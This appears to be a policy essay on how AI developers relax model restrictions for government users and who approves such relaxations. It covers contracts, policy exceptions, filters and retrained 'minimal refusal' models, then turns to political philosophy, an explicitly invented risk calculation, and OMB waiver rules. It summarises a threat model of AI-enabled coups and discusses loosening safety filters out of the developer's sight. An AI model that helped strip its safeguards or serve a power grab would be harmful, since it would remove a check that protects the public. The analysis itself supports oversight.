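# Publishing who may relax AI restrictions for government users

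## How an AI system's restrictions are relaxed for a government customer

AI companies limit what their general-purpose models will do, and when they sell those models to governments they sometimes loosen the limits for that customer alone. Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, did so openly in June 2025 with Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies working in classified environments. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* lists better handling of classified material as the first improvement, as the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". This implies that the ordinary Claude models refuse more often, which makes sense when a member of the public pastes in a secret document but hinders an analyst whose job is to read it.

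Anthropic's announcement credits "direct feedback from our government customers" for the models' design and says they went through the same safety testing as every other Claude model. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) adds that the models can run in top-secret environments. Anthropic's announcement does not say which agency asked for fewer refusals, which official made the request, or who at the company agreed to it.

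A *setting* is anything that determines what an AI system will do for a given customer, such as a contract term, an instruction, a filter or special training. A *relaxation* changes a setting so that a government user can do something the developer's ordinary rules would prevent. The *approval chain* is the sequence of people who must request, approve, carry out or be told of a relaxation. With Claude Gov, the setting was the models' training, and the relaxation was their greater readiness to work on classified text. All the public knows about the approval chain is that some agencies gave feedback and that Anthropic built the models.

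Some relaxations only stop a model from mistakenly refusing requests, and Claude Gov's may well be of this kind. Others allow a use that the developer's published rules forbid. An outsider who knows only that a government model refuses less cannot tell which kind of change the developer made.

A developer can relax restrictions at five layers. Contract terms state what the customer may do. A written exception lifts part of the *usage policy*, the developer's published rules on what customers may use its AI for. Standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation, set its role and limits. *Safety filters*, also called classifiers, are software around the model that blocks certain requests or answers. The developer can also train a separate model that responds differently from the public one. The speeds in the table are rough estimates based on the work each change involves,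 except in the contract row, which draws on documents that carry dates.

| Layer | Who must act | How fast | Record it leaves | Who can see the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | An official with authority to sign for the agency, and a company signatory | Weeks to months; OpenAI signed two Pentagon amendments three weeks apart | A signed, dated amendment | Both parties; the public through records requests, with redactions |
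| Exception to the usage policy | The developer, which decides whether to offer it; the agency, which accepts the terms | Days to months | Usually a clause in the customer's contract, sometimes a general policy page | Both parties; the public may learn that exceptions exist, seldom who holds one |
| Standing instructions | Whoever runs the application: developer, contractor or agency | Minutes to hours | An edited text, plus a log entry if the operator keeps logs | Staff who run the application |
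| Safety filters | Whoever operates the filter, often the developer | Hours to days | A configuration change, with an application file where a formal program exists | The operator's staff; users may only notice fewer blocks |
| Separately trained model | The developer's research and engineering staff, working from the agency's stated needs | Weeks to months | A new model version, test results, often an item in a contract | Developer and agency; the public if the developer announces it |

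### Permission: contracts and policy exceptions

Contracts and policy exceptions change what a customer is allowed to do. The fullest public view of them comes from records that The Intercept, a US news site, obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The more than 400 pages cover the Defense Department's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes four deals signed in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, and later amendments that added to what the companies had to deliver. The government blacked out its descriptions of the new items, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Outsiders can often learn little more from such records than that the terms changed and roughly when.

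It is sometimes hard to tell which version of a contract was signed. One document in the release, a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003, listed "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security work among the deliverables and defined them as having "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, told the reporters hours later to disregard the confirmation, and said some days afterwards that it was not the final text. OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the wording, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman also said that the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

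Those denials are specific, on the record and consistent with each other, so the Pentagon probably asked for the language and did not get it. It is less clear what the parties wrote in its place. A separate page shows that both sides agreed to some version of P00003 on February 6, 2026. The next version, dated three weeks later on February 27, extended the deal to classified networks and kept the heading about mission models, but the government redacted all the text under that heading. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the later deal "definitely rushed".

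An "any lawful use" clause is a contract term that lets the government use the AI for any purpose the law allows, even one the developer's published usage policy forbids. The limits then come from statutes, directives and the government's own interpretation of them.

Such wording is now common in US defense contracts. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) names eight companies that agreed in May to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

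A clause of this sort doesn't change the software. The model may still refuse a request that the contract permits, because its training and filters are the same as before. Google's April agreement also requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to The Star's *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI, which sells under nearly the same permission, says it retains "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

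Contracts can also restore limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in a July statement that its Defense Department contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept interprets the February deal's wording as ultimately allowing any use the government deems legal. A section of the February 27 amendment headed "System Oversight" might help settle the disagreement, but the government redacted all of it.

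Written exceptions to a usage policy are similar to contract terms, and Anthropic writes its exceptions into contracts. The difference is that the developer also publishes a general rule about when it will relax its other rules. Anthropic began doing this in 2024, when its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced a set of contractual exceptions "carefully calibrated to enable beneficial uses by carefully selected government agencies". The rule now appears in two places.

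Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the text current in late November 2026, says the company may agree special terms with some government customers, fitting the restrictions to each one's "public mission and legal authorities". It may do so only if "in Anthropic's judgment" the contractual restrictions and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms the policy addresses. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), a help-center page dated March 16, repeats the clause. Its one example is that selected government entities may be allowed to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis in accordance with applicable law. The page says all other restrictions remain, including the bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design or use, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations.

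The help-center page also lists what the company weighs:

- its own assessment of whether the models suit the proposed use;
- the agency's legal authorities;
- how willing the agency is to keep up a dialogue with Anthropic;
- the safeguards against misuse and mistakes;
- the degree of independent and democratic oversight over the agency and its use of AI, including legislative constraints.

The company lists criteria rather than only reserving discretion, and the last one makes outside supervision of the agency part of its test. But both documents leave the decision to "Anthropic" without naming an officer, committee or team. They also do not specify which agency official may ask for an exception, whether a lawyer must vouch for the legal authority, how long an exception lasts, or whether the legislators whose oversight the company considers are told that it was granted.

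The two documents also differ in which models they cover. The help-center page applies only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's scheme for grading how dangerous its models could be, so it excludes any model rated higher. The clause in the usage policy has no such limit. If both are in force as written, the general power to tailor restrictions extends to models that the page explaining it does not cover.

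According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's models in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". The help-center page dated that same month says the ban on weapons use stays in place for government customers, and the current usage policy lists targeting software as prohibited weapons work. A contract may have relaxed the ban in a way the public page does not describe, the company may read the ban more narrowly than its wording suggests, or the military may have gone beyond its terms. Readers cannot tell from the published policy which explanation is correct, and the Journal's report rests on the newspaper's own sources.

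Anthropic keeps superseded versions of its *Usage Policy* online, and an older version already had the same government clause, so anyone can compare the wording over time. The individual contracts signed under that clause have no comparable archive.

### Behavior: instructions, filters and training

Standing instructions are probably the easiest layer to change and the hardest for an outsider to reconstruct afterwards. Whoever runs the application, which may be an agency's own technical staff, can usually edit them without a new signature from anyone. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot service, launched in December 2025 on Google's Gemini, and The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* reports that it serves a workforce of three million. An edit to shared instructions in a service like that could reach every user the same afternoon. Instructions have less force than the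 other technical layers, though, because the model's training and any filters still apply.

The developer's rules also apply to this layer. Anthropic forbids customers from bypassing its guardrails "without prior authorization from Anthropic", including by instructing the model to produce harmful outputs. This implies that somebody at the company can give such authorization, but as with the government clause, the policy does not say who.

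The process for relaxing filters is in some cases more visible. Under Anthropic's policy, real-time safeguards may block or limit certain outputs, but customers in some fields can apply for adjusted safeguards through a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, each with its own eligibility criteria. Both programs are open to private and public applicants. They show that a developer can handle filter changes through a standing procedure, which presumably leaves a record. A government customer may instead get the same result by contract, in which case the contract sets the procedure. Filter changes are also easy to undo, provided that the developer still operates the filter.

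A separately trained model is the most durable kind of relaxation because the change is in every copy of the model. It is also the kind that a vague description hides most about. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably meant "little or no safeguards on the model being used". Her worry is fair, since the phrase has no stated limit, but she inferred this meaning from a definition in a document that both parties disown. The phrase could also cover a model that agrees to summarize a secret cable but still refuses to help design a nerve agent. Settling what a given government version does would require the developer's tests of the model and the list of request types it was trained to accept. Neither has to be public, and Anthropic announced Claude Gov by choice.

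A new round of training does not necessarily require a new agreement. All four of the 2025 Pentagon contracts provide for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems, according to The Intercept. Such language can cover repeated adjustments by the developer's engineers under a single agreement. In its court complaint against the government, excerpted in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic likewise says that it "developed Claude models that help the Department to protect national security". The complaint arose from the company's refusal to drop contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

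New reporting duties may not make any of this public. A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would require companies with Pentagon AI deals of $100 million or more to report their security practices, who has access to the files that make up a model, and past evasions of safeguards. The companies would have to certify the information at least every 90 days. As Vincent describes it, the information goes to the Defense Department, which would already have the record of any relaxation it requested itself.

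### Where the model runs

Who is involved in relaxing a restriction can depend on whose computers the model runs on. In the developer's own cloud, every request passes through the developer's systems, so the company can change a filter for one account, monitor the results and reverse the change the same day. The developer can also enforce its rules most effectively there. Anthropic says that its Safeguards Team monitors use and that the company may throttle, suspend or terminate access when it suspects a violation. An agency using the developer's cloud has to go through the developer to get a relaxation, at least for filters and training.

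A government cloud puts a third party between the developer and the government customer. The model runs either in a part of a commercial cloud that a provider such as Amazon Web Services operates to government security standards, or inside another contractor's software. Anthropic's models reached classified networks through contractors' software. When it announced its 2025 Defense Department agreement, Anthropic described Claude as "integrated into mission workflows on classified networks" through partners like Palantir, the data-analysis company. The contractor may write the standing instructions and the cloud provider may hold the logs, while the developer supplies the model and perhaps the filters. Anthropic's usage policy covers customers who come through cloud providers and resellers, but whether the company can detect a breach depends on what information those intermediaries pass back.

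An *air-gapped deployment* is a copy of the model on a network cut off from the internet, where the developer may be unable to see anything. The Next Web reports that under Google's classified agreement, the company cannot see what queries officials run, what answers the model gives, or what decisions follow. Employees who opposed the deal made the same point before it was signed. Given the reported duty to adjust filters on request, the developer helps relax a restriction but cannot see the effects. It also cannot undo the change remotely and must rely on the agency to install a new version.

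Not every classified network works this way. OpenAI's February deal covers classified networks, and The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports OpenAI's claim that it kept full control of its "Safety Stack", meaning its filters and related protections. The evidence for this claim is OpenAI's own blog post. If the claim is right, a developer can keep control of the filters in a classified setting when the contract and the hosting allow it. To work out the approval chain, it therefore helps more to know whether the developer's staff can reach the system and whether the developer can switch it off than to know whether the network is classified.

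The February 27 amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, and their postings can include combatant commands, according to The Intercept. Their stated task is to help government employees deploy and use the system. One of these engineers could end up relaxing restrictions on a network that company headquarters cannot see. The redacted oversight section might cover whether the engineer would need approval from headquarters first.

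*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which a former Google DeepMind researcher drafted for adoption by an AI company, proposes tying the choice of hosting to the risk of the use. Any application that involves targeting, or profiling people who are not already under investigation, would have to run in the cloud, where the developer would control monitoring and filters and could suspend use. The developer could provide air-gapped copies only for other work, and only of models from which it had removed general targeting and profiling capabilities. The removal should make repurposing the model cost more than the result is worth.

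The plan has an obvious drawback for a defense ministry, since the uses the ministry most wants to keep secret would have to run where a private company can watch and interrupt them. According to the framework, no major cloud provider has adopted anything comparable. The plan still follows from how the layers work. Once a general-purpose model is on a network its developer cannot reach, the agency controls the standing instructions and perhaps the filters. The developer's last dependable chance to limit the system is then the training it does before delivery.

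## Why the power to change behavior may matter more than the behavior allowed today

Anyone who reads an AI developer's usage policy learns what the system may do for its customers today. Anyone who knows which official can have that policy set aside learns something about what the system may do next year. The argument for publishing the approval chain holds that a citizen has more use for the knowledge about next year. It runs as follows:

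1. Developers and agencies can change many settings quickly and cheaply.
2. Citizens usually cannot see a change when it happens.
3. So today's settings are weak evidence of next year's.
4. The rules on who may change settings, within what limits and with whose knowledge, are better evidence.
5. Thus citizens have more reason to know those rules than to know today's settings.

The conclusion is comparative, so someone who accepts it may still want to publish both who can change the behavior and what behavior is allowed today. The claims about speed and visibility hold to different degrees for different layers of settings. Getting from "better evidence" to "more reason to know" also requires explaining why a power should matter to people even if nobody has used it on them. Legal and political philosophers have written about this for decades, mostly with legislatures, employers and slaveholders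 in mind.

### Rules, and rules for changing them

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of the difference between a rule and a power to change rules. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he calls rules that impose duties "primary". They require people to do or avoid certain things, whether they wish to or not. "Secondary" rules are about primary rules and confer powers. Some set out how to recognize a valid rule, and others empower judges to decide whether someone has broken one. "Rules of change" empower a person or body to introduce new primary rules and remove old ones. They may also specify who holds this power, limit it, and set a procedure for using it.

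Hart imagines a community with only primary rules, where nobody can deliberately amend a rule. Rules change only gradually, as when people first punish a deviation severely, later tolerate it and eventually stop noticing it. Someone who learns the community's current rules therefore knows nearly everything about next year's rules. This stops being true once one member has the power to amend them. Hart does not draw this conclusion himself, but it is the simplest version of the argument that the power to change an AI's behavior may matter more than the behavior allowed today.

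Hart's vocabulary fits AI contracts quite well. Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance is a primary rule for its customers, and the clause that lets the company agree to special terms with government agencies is a rule of change. Hart, citing the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, compares making a contract to the exercise of limited legislative powers by individuals, so an agency and a developer who sign an exception are legislating for one system. Anthropic's clause sets criteria that limit this power somewhat, but it doesn't name a person or procedure for using it. Because the clause rests on one company's judgment, it resembles Hart's imaginary kingdom of Rex I, where whatever Rex enacts is law, more than a parliament, although outsiders can at least read the criteria.

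Hart offers less help on whether citizens should know any of this. In the next chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, he sets two conditions for a legal system to exist. Citizens must generally obey the primary rules, and officials must accept the secondary rules as common public standards and criticize one another's lapses from them. Citizens need not know the secondary rules, and Hart thinks a large share of people in a modern state have no general conception of them. He allows for an extreme case in which only officials use the tests of legal validity. Such a society, he says, "might be deplorably sheeplike; the sheep might end in the slaughter-house", yet it would still have a legal system. Hart therefore gives a reason for officials to have a settled approval chain that they all recognize, but a citizen's claim to see that chain needs a different basis.

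### A power that nobody has used

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit says that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere arbitrarily with some of the other's choices (quoted in Gädeke, *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, 2019). Pettit holds that such a capacity seriously compromises freedom even if its holder never uses it (*Review of Philip Pettit's Republicanism*, 2018). In an interview with Persuasion, he gives the example of a Roman slave whose master is so kindly and gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The Romans still considered that slave unfree because he had a master.

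Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, a paper for a New York University colloquium, gives the more familiar example of an employer who has the power to fire workers for speaking out about the government but lets everyone say what they like at election time. The workers can speak freely only while the employer is willing to let them. Pettit uses "arbitrary" descriptively, to mean roughly "unchecked", so even a well-meaning employer has arbitrary power.

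Suppose an agency's AI system refuses to profile people who are not under investigation, but one official can lift that restriction alone. On Pettit's account, those people have a complaint even before anyone changes the setting. If the agency published only its current settings, it would reassure them without removing the official's power, which is the basis of their complaint. Publishing the approval chain would not remove that power either, but they would know about it and could object.

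Pettit distinguishes two reasons to worry about such an official. One is the probability that the official will interfere, which depends on the official's intentions. The other is the official's power to interfere, which remains even if the official is unlikely to use it. Pettit also distinguishes power that someone holds now from power that someone might come to hold. He needs this distinction because of a criticism from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who argues that if the mere possibility of interference were enough for domination, everybody would be dominated by any group that might someday band together against them. If a directive authorizes an official to approve relaxations, that official has the power today. Congress might authorize a different official next year, but that is only a possibility, and a published chain could reasonably leave it out.

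Gädeke thinks there is a deeper problem with defining domination by the capacity to interfere, since any mugger has that capacity over a passer-by. If capacity is all that matters, the idea of domination becomes far too broad to describe social reality, and if it isn't, the idea becomes an ordinary worry about interference. AI systems raise the same difficulty, because a technician with the right password can edit the standing instructions, and so can an intruder who steals it. A list of everyone able to relax a restriction would be long and nearly useless, but a list of only those with the authority to do so might omit the person most likely to make an improper change.

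Pettit wants citizens to limit the government's discretion by choosing who serves in it and by contesting its decisions in the courts, in the media or on the streets. Under what he calls the tough-luck test, people who lose from a public decision should also have good reason to think that the system, working properly, would have produced it even without ill will from officials. If an agency relaxes its limits on profiling and an AI system then flags a woman, she can apply the test only if she knows who should have approved the change and on what grounds. Pettit does not apply the test to AI, but this seems to me the most direct argument from his theory for publishing the approval chain.

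### Secrets that nobody knows to ask about

Citizens who cannot see changes may or may not know that something is being hidden from them. In the law review article *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) calls a secret deep when a small group of similarly placed officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something, and shallow when members of the public understand that officials are withholding a particular item from them. Most secrets fall somewhere in between, depending on how many people know of them, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

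The blacked-out section headed "System Oversight" in OpenAI's February contract with the Pentagon is a fairly shallow secret. Outsiders know that the parties agreed to something under that heading, and they can argue about it or sue for it. An unwritten understanding that a few officials may have a filter switched off, under no published rule, would be close to a deep secret. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that people can hardly use the Freedom of Information Act to request records they don't know exist. The Intercept could sue for the Pentagon's AI agreements because the public knew the deals existed.

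Pozen's remedy, as Unredacted describes it, is general disclosure in place of specific disclosure. Publishing an approval chain would let the public know that a power to relax restrictions exists and who holds it, without revealing which systems' restrictions an agency has relaxed.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson had already defended a similar compromise in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999). He argues that democracy requires publicity so that citizens can hold officials to account, but that some policies citizens have good reason to want would fail if officials carried them out in public. He concludes that a government may keep a policy or process secret if it makes the decision to do so in public. A tax authority, for example, can publish who may order an audit and on what grounds without naming the people it is about to audit.

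In *Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, Sagar cites Thompson and argues that elections can serve as oversight only if citizens have a right to the information they need to judge officials. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy*, a later essay on Thompson's defense, links the problem to the idea that political authority is content-independent, meaning that a decision binds people because of who made it, whatever its merits. If so, citizens who cannot inspect a secret decision can judge it only by its source, and the less they can see of the decision, the more it matters who made it and what powers that person has. This is probably the best philosophical support for treating the approval chain as more important than the settings, at least where the settings are secret.

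Having to publish rules may also affect what officials write in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity discusses Immanuel Kant's test of whether the principle behind an action could survive disclosure, which allows the action itself to stay secret. The entry quotes the philosopher David Luban, who argued in 1996 that the surest way to get policies that could withstand publicity is to make actual publicity more likely. An agency might let any program manager relax a safety filter if the rule were secret, but it would probably hesitate if it had to publish the rule.

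### When the people who might refuse are gone

Leaders who want to do something improper have always needed other people to carry it out, and those people sometimes refuse. In 2004, for example, senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign over a secret surveillance program. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organization Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this limit.

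The summary of *AI-enabled coups* begins by observing that even dictators rely on others today, since military force needs personnel and government action needs civil servants. The paper focuses on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects the most likely to use such AI to stage a coup, which it thinks could happen even in established democracies. In one scenario, a few senior officials gain exclusive access to these capabilities and use them to build up power until they can seize the rest.

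The same mechanism affects ordinary administration, though less dramatically. If a clerk refuses to compile a list of protesters, her superior has to persuade, threaten or replace her, but if an AI system refuses, whoever can relax its restrictions can get the list. As agencies move work from clerks to AI, the power to refuse passes to the people who approve such changes, and if only one person's approval is needed, there may be nobody else who can refuse.

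This reasoning supports the argument, with two qualifications. First, clerks often comply, and an AI system may refuse more dependably than a frightened employee, so automation can also strengthen a limit if the system's settings are hard to relax. Second, systems that only draft and summarize leave most of the staff in place. The effect should be larger where software carries out a whole task, with no one at each step who could object.

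Davidson and colleagues address both how AI systems may behave and who has the power to change that. They want AI projects to design and enforce rules against misuse and to audit systems for secret loyalties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of advanced AI, increase oversight of the leading projects and buy critical systems from several independent providers. Buying from several providers makes a government less dependent on any one company, but it also makes it easier to replace a company that refuses to relax its restrictions.

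### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented figures shows how a weak approval chain can undo strict settings. One agency has strict settings, but a single official can relax them unseen, and there is a 3% chance of this each month. Another agency has looser settings, but relaxing them further requires two approvals and notice to legislators, and the monthly chance is 0.2%.

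If an agency has a chance p of relaxing its restrictions each month, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one relaxation in n months is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over 48 months, that is 1 − 0.97⁴⁸, or about 77%, for the strict agency and 1 − 0.998⁴⁸, or about 9%, for the looser one. A citizen who compared only the published restrictions would have thought the strict agency safer.

Whether it is less safe depends on how much harm each setting does. Suppose a month under the strict settings does 1 unit of harm, a month under the looser settings does 2, and a month after a relaxation does 10 in either agency. Suppose also that a relaxation starts at the beginning of a month and lasts for the rest of the four years. The table gives the averages, with three variations.

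| Arrangement | Monthly chance of relaxation | Chance within 48 months | Average months relaxed | Average total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict settings, one official, unseen | 3% | 77% | 23.2 | 256 |
| Looser settings, two approvals and notice | 0.2% | 9% | 2.3 | 114 |
| Strict settings, one official who relaxes them less often | 0.5% | 21% | 5.4 | 97 |
| Looser settings, second approver who agrees half the time | 1.5% | 52% | 14.1 | 209 |
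| Strict settings, two approvals and notice | 0.2% | 9% | 2.3 | 69 |

With the original rates, the looser agency does less than half the harm of the strict one, and it would still do less until its everyday settings were about five times as harmful as the strict ones. If the lone official relaxes the settings only 0.5% of the time, the strict agency does less harm, 97 units against 114. The strict agency also does slightly less harm at the original rates if a relaxed month does 3 units of harm instead of 10. Combining strict settings with two approvals and notice does the least harm, so the example gives no reason to trade one for the other.

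The 0.2% figure also depends on a demanding assumption. If officials at each agency ask for a relaxation in 3% of months, the second approver and the prospect of notice must together stop fourteen of every fifteen requests. An approver who shares the requester's superior and deadlines may stop far fewer. The assumption that months are independent is also doubtful, because a war or terrorist attack would put pressure on both approvers at once.

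Pettit's distinction between probability and power affects how to read the table. The strict agency's monthly rate might be low only because its current official is scrupulous, and a successor could raise it immediately. Lovett and Pettit, in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, hold that where one party has the power to interfere, protections should make non-interference as probable as possible in each scenario. The relevant number is then the chance of a relaxation given that an official wants one. That chance is 100% for the lone official, however rarely that official wants one, and one in fifteen with the second approver and notice.

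### Objections to the premises

The argument is weakest where settings are hard to change. Both parties must sign to change a contract term, and a model on an air-gapped network keeps its training until someone installs a new version. Such a system resembles Hart's community without rules of change, and its current settings are most of what an outsider needs to know. A defender can reply that other layers may still change. Agency staff may be able to edit the model's standing instructions, and under an "any lawful use" clause government lawyers can widen the permitted uses by reinterpreting a statute, without changing the contract or the software. How much this matters depends on how well the model's training holds up when its instructions change.

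The claim that the power to change behavior matters more than the behavior allowed today fails for anyone whom a current use is already hurting. It is more plausible for people whom the system does not yet affect but whom a change might reach in the coming years. If the Wall Street Journal's account of US Central Command using Claude for target identification in Iran is right, the people near those targets had far more reason to care what the system was allowed to do that month than who might change its permissions later. Kolodny similarly objects that Pettit's theory focuses on counterfactual worlds when it should focus on the actual one. In the numerical example, too, the strict agency does less cumulative harm than the looser one until the eighth month.

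People also need to know today's settings to recognize a relaxation. Someone who knows that a deputy secretary may approve exceptions, but doesn't know the current rules, cannot tell a minor adjustment from the removal of a ban.

If a government published only that the deputy secretary may approve any relaxation, for any purpose and for as long as she likes, citizens would learn whom to blame but almost nothing about what to expect. The premise about authority therefore depends heavily on the phrase "within what limits", and those limits are themselves a kind of setting. For example, a rule that no one in the chain may lift the ban on profiling people who are not under investigation describes both who can change what and what the system will not do. The most useful part of a published approval chain might be its list of restrictions that nobody can relax, and that list describes behavior.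 This blurs the contrast between behavior and the power to change it, on which the conclusion rests, but the argument still favors publishing the limits on change over publishing all the current settings.

A last objection is that people would learn something from publication but probably wouldn't benefit from it. Citizens do not elect deputy secretaries, and a court may refuse to hear people who cannot prove that a secret relaxation affected them. The agency could also cite its published chain as evidence of careful supervision. In *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a Harvard dissertation, Bruno concludes that disclosure alone often fails to produce the results its advocates promise and that mandating it is rarely enough. He proposes adversarial practices for checking unjustified secrecy and stresses the work of interpreting what governments disclose.

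Sagar answers that the right to information comes first, and that whether or how citizens use it is a separate question. That seems right, since people can't contest a power they don't know about. But publication can still give false comfort, and the risk is greatest when a government publishes the formal chain of approval but nothing about whether officials follow it. Readers would know who was supposed to approve a relaxation, and they might wrongly assume that someone outside the agency could stop one.

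## Which officials may ask for or approve a relaxation

A list of the offices in an approval chain is useful only if the reader knows what each one does. Suppose an immigration analyst wants an AI system to sort visa applicants by the opinions they post online, and the system's settings prevent it. The analyst is the *user*. In a well-run department, she cannot go to the developer herself. She has to persuade a *requester*, perhaps a program manager, who is authorized to ask on the department's behalf. An *approver* then decides whether to grant the request. If the sorting harms people, an *answerable official*, often a department head who never saw the request, has to explain it to a court or a committee of Congress.

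News reports usually name an institution instead of these officials. The story that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates" identifies none of them, and neither does the report that Google must adjust its filters when the government asks. A complaint from a few analysts and an order from the secretary would both be reported as "the government asked". The roles also need separating because giving one person two of them removes a check, as when a program manager is allowed to approve his own requests.

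Only a contracting officer, an official with written authority to bind the government, can amend an ordinary federal contract, so the official who signs a relaxation may have had no say in whether it was wise. Contracting officers are still a useful precedent for publishing who may approve one. For decades the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, required agencies to make the limits of each officer's authority readily available to the public. That rulebook does not cover "other transactions", the kind of agreement OpenAI made with the Pentagon in 2025.

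### What delegation does to a published title

*Delegation* means passing the power to approve down to a subordinate, and the rules on it largely determine how much the public can learn from a published title. Suppose a directive has the deputy secretary approve all relaxations. If she may delegate freely, a lawyer four levels below her could be making the decisions within a month, and the title would identify only the official who answers for them. If she may delegate only to officials above a certain rank, the public at least knows how senior the approver must be. The title reliably identifies the person who decides only if she may not delegate at all, though her staff will probably still write the memo she signs.

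US law leans toward the permissive reading. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that officials may presumptively delegate a statutory power to their subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise. If a rule doesn't mention delegation, the named official can therefore presumably delegate. The court presumed the opposite for outsiders, so an agency would need clear permission from Congress to give such a power to a private company. An OpenAI engineer working inside a military command could presumably carry out a relaxation, or agree to it for OpenAI, but could not approve it for the government.

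### Civilian agencies and the Chief AI Officer

The most detailed public rule on AI waivers in the United States covers civilian uses. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies, issued it in 2025 as *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21). It sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and, where appropriate, a way to appeal.

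Each agency's Chief AI Officer may waive one or more of these safeguards for a specific application. The officer must first assess the risks of that system in its setting and determine in writing that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is much broader than the first, and the officer decides whether it applies. The officer may revoke a waiver at any time, must certify each year that it is still valid, and may not delegate any of these responsibilities.

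The officer must keep a central record of waivers, reassess them if conditions change significantly, and report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking one, giving the scope, justification and evidence. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and government-wide policy permit, or state that it has no waivers. An outsider can therefore learn the approver's title, the reasons for the decision, and that no lower-ranking official made it.

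OMB also requires the Chief AI Officer to be a senior executive or the equivalent in large departments, and at least a grade 14 civil servant (roughly upper-middle management) in smaller agencies. The officer may waive safeguards but is also responsible for promoting AI adoption across the agency, which gives them a professional reason to grant waivers. The officer must coordinate with "other relevant officials", but the memorandum gives none of them a veto.

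A waiver under M-25-21 lifts a duty on the agency, such as testing, but does not change what the AI system refuses. The memorandum names no official who may ask a developer to loosen a filter or retrain a model. Its closest provision requires agencies to let trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level" accept the risk of a high-impact use, and OMB encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for the mission's outcome. The official who accepts the risk signs the impact assessment after seeing comments from a reviewer in the agency who did not help develop the system.

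Impact assessments must also cover reassessment after a "significant modification", which includes a change in functionality that meaningfully alters the AI's impact. Turning off a filter that stopped a system from profiling people would probably qualify. If so, a civilian agency that relaxed a high-impact system would need a new assessment, and the program official who wanted the change could be the one who signs it. OMB keeps waiver decisions at the top of the agency but encourages agencies to delegate risk acceptance to lower-level officials, and a relaxation seems more likely to count as risk acceptance.

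An agency can also avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a use is not high-impact. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, such as identifying criminal suspects or assessing visa applicants, but an "appropriate agency official" can conclude otherwise and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing. That officer may revisit the conclusion but does not have to approve it first. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, US Customs and Border Protection reclassified an identity tool for travelers in this way, published no justification, and erased its earlier entries on safeguards. OMB requires agencies to publish a summary of these determinations too, so the agency seems to have fallen short of the rule unless it explained itself elsewhere.

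Agencies differ widely in how often they label AI uses high-impact. Such uses make up 59% of the Department of Veterans Affairs' 2025 inventory, 36% of the Justice Department's and 23% of Homeland Security's, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* The Department of Health and Human Services applies the label to only two of its nearly 450 uses. The agencies do different work, and FedScoop could not tell whether the health department had misclassified anything. Still, a department that rarely applies the label will seldom need its Chief AI Officer to sign a waiver.

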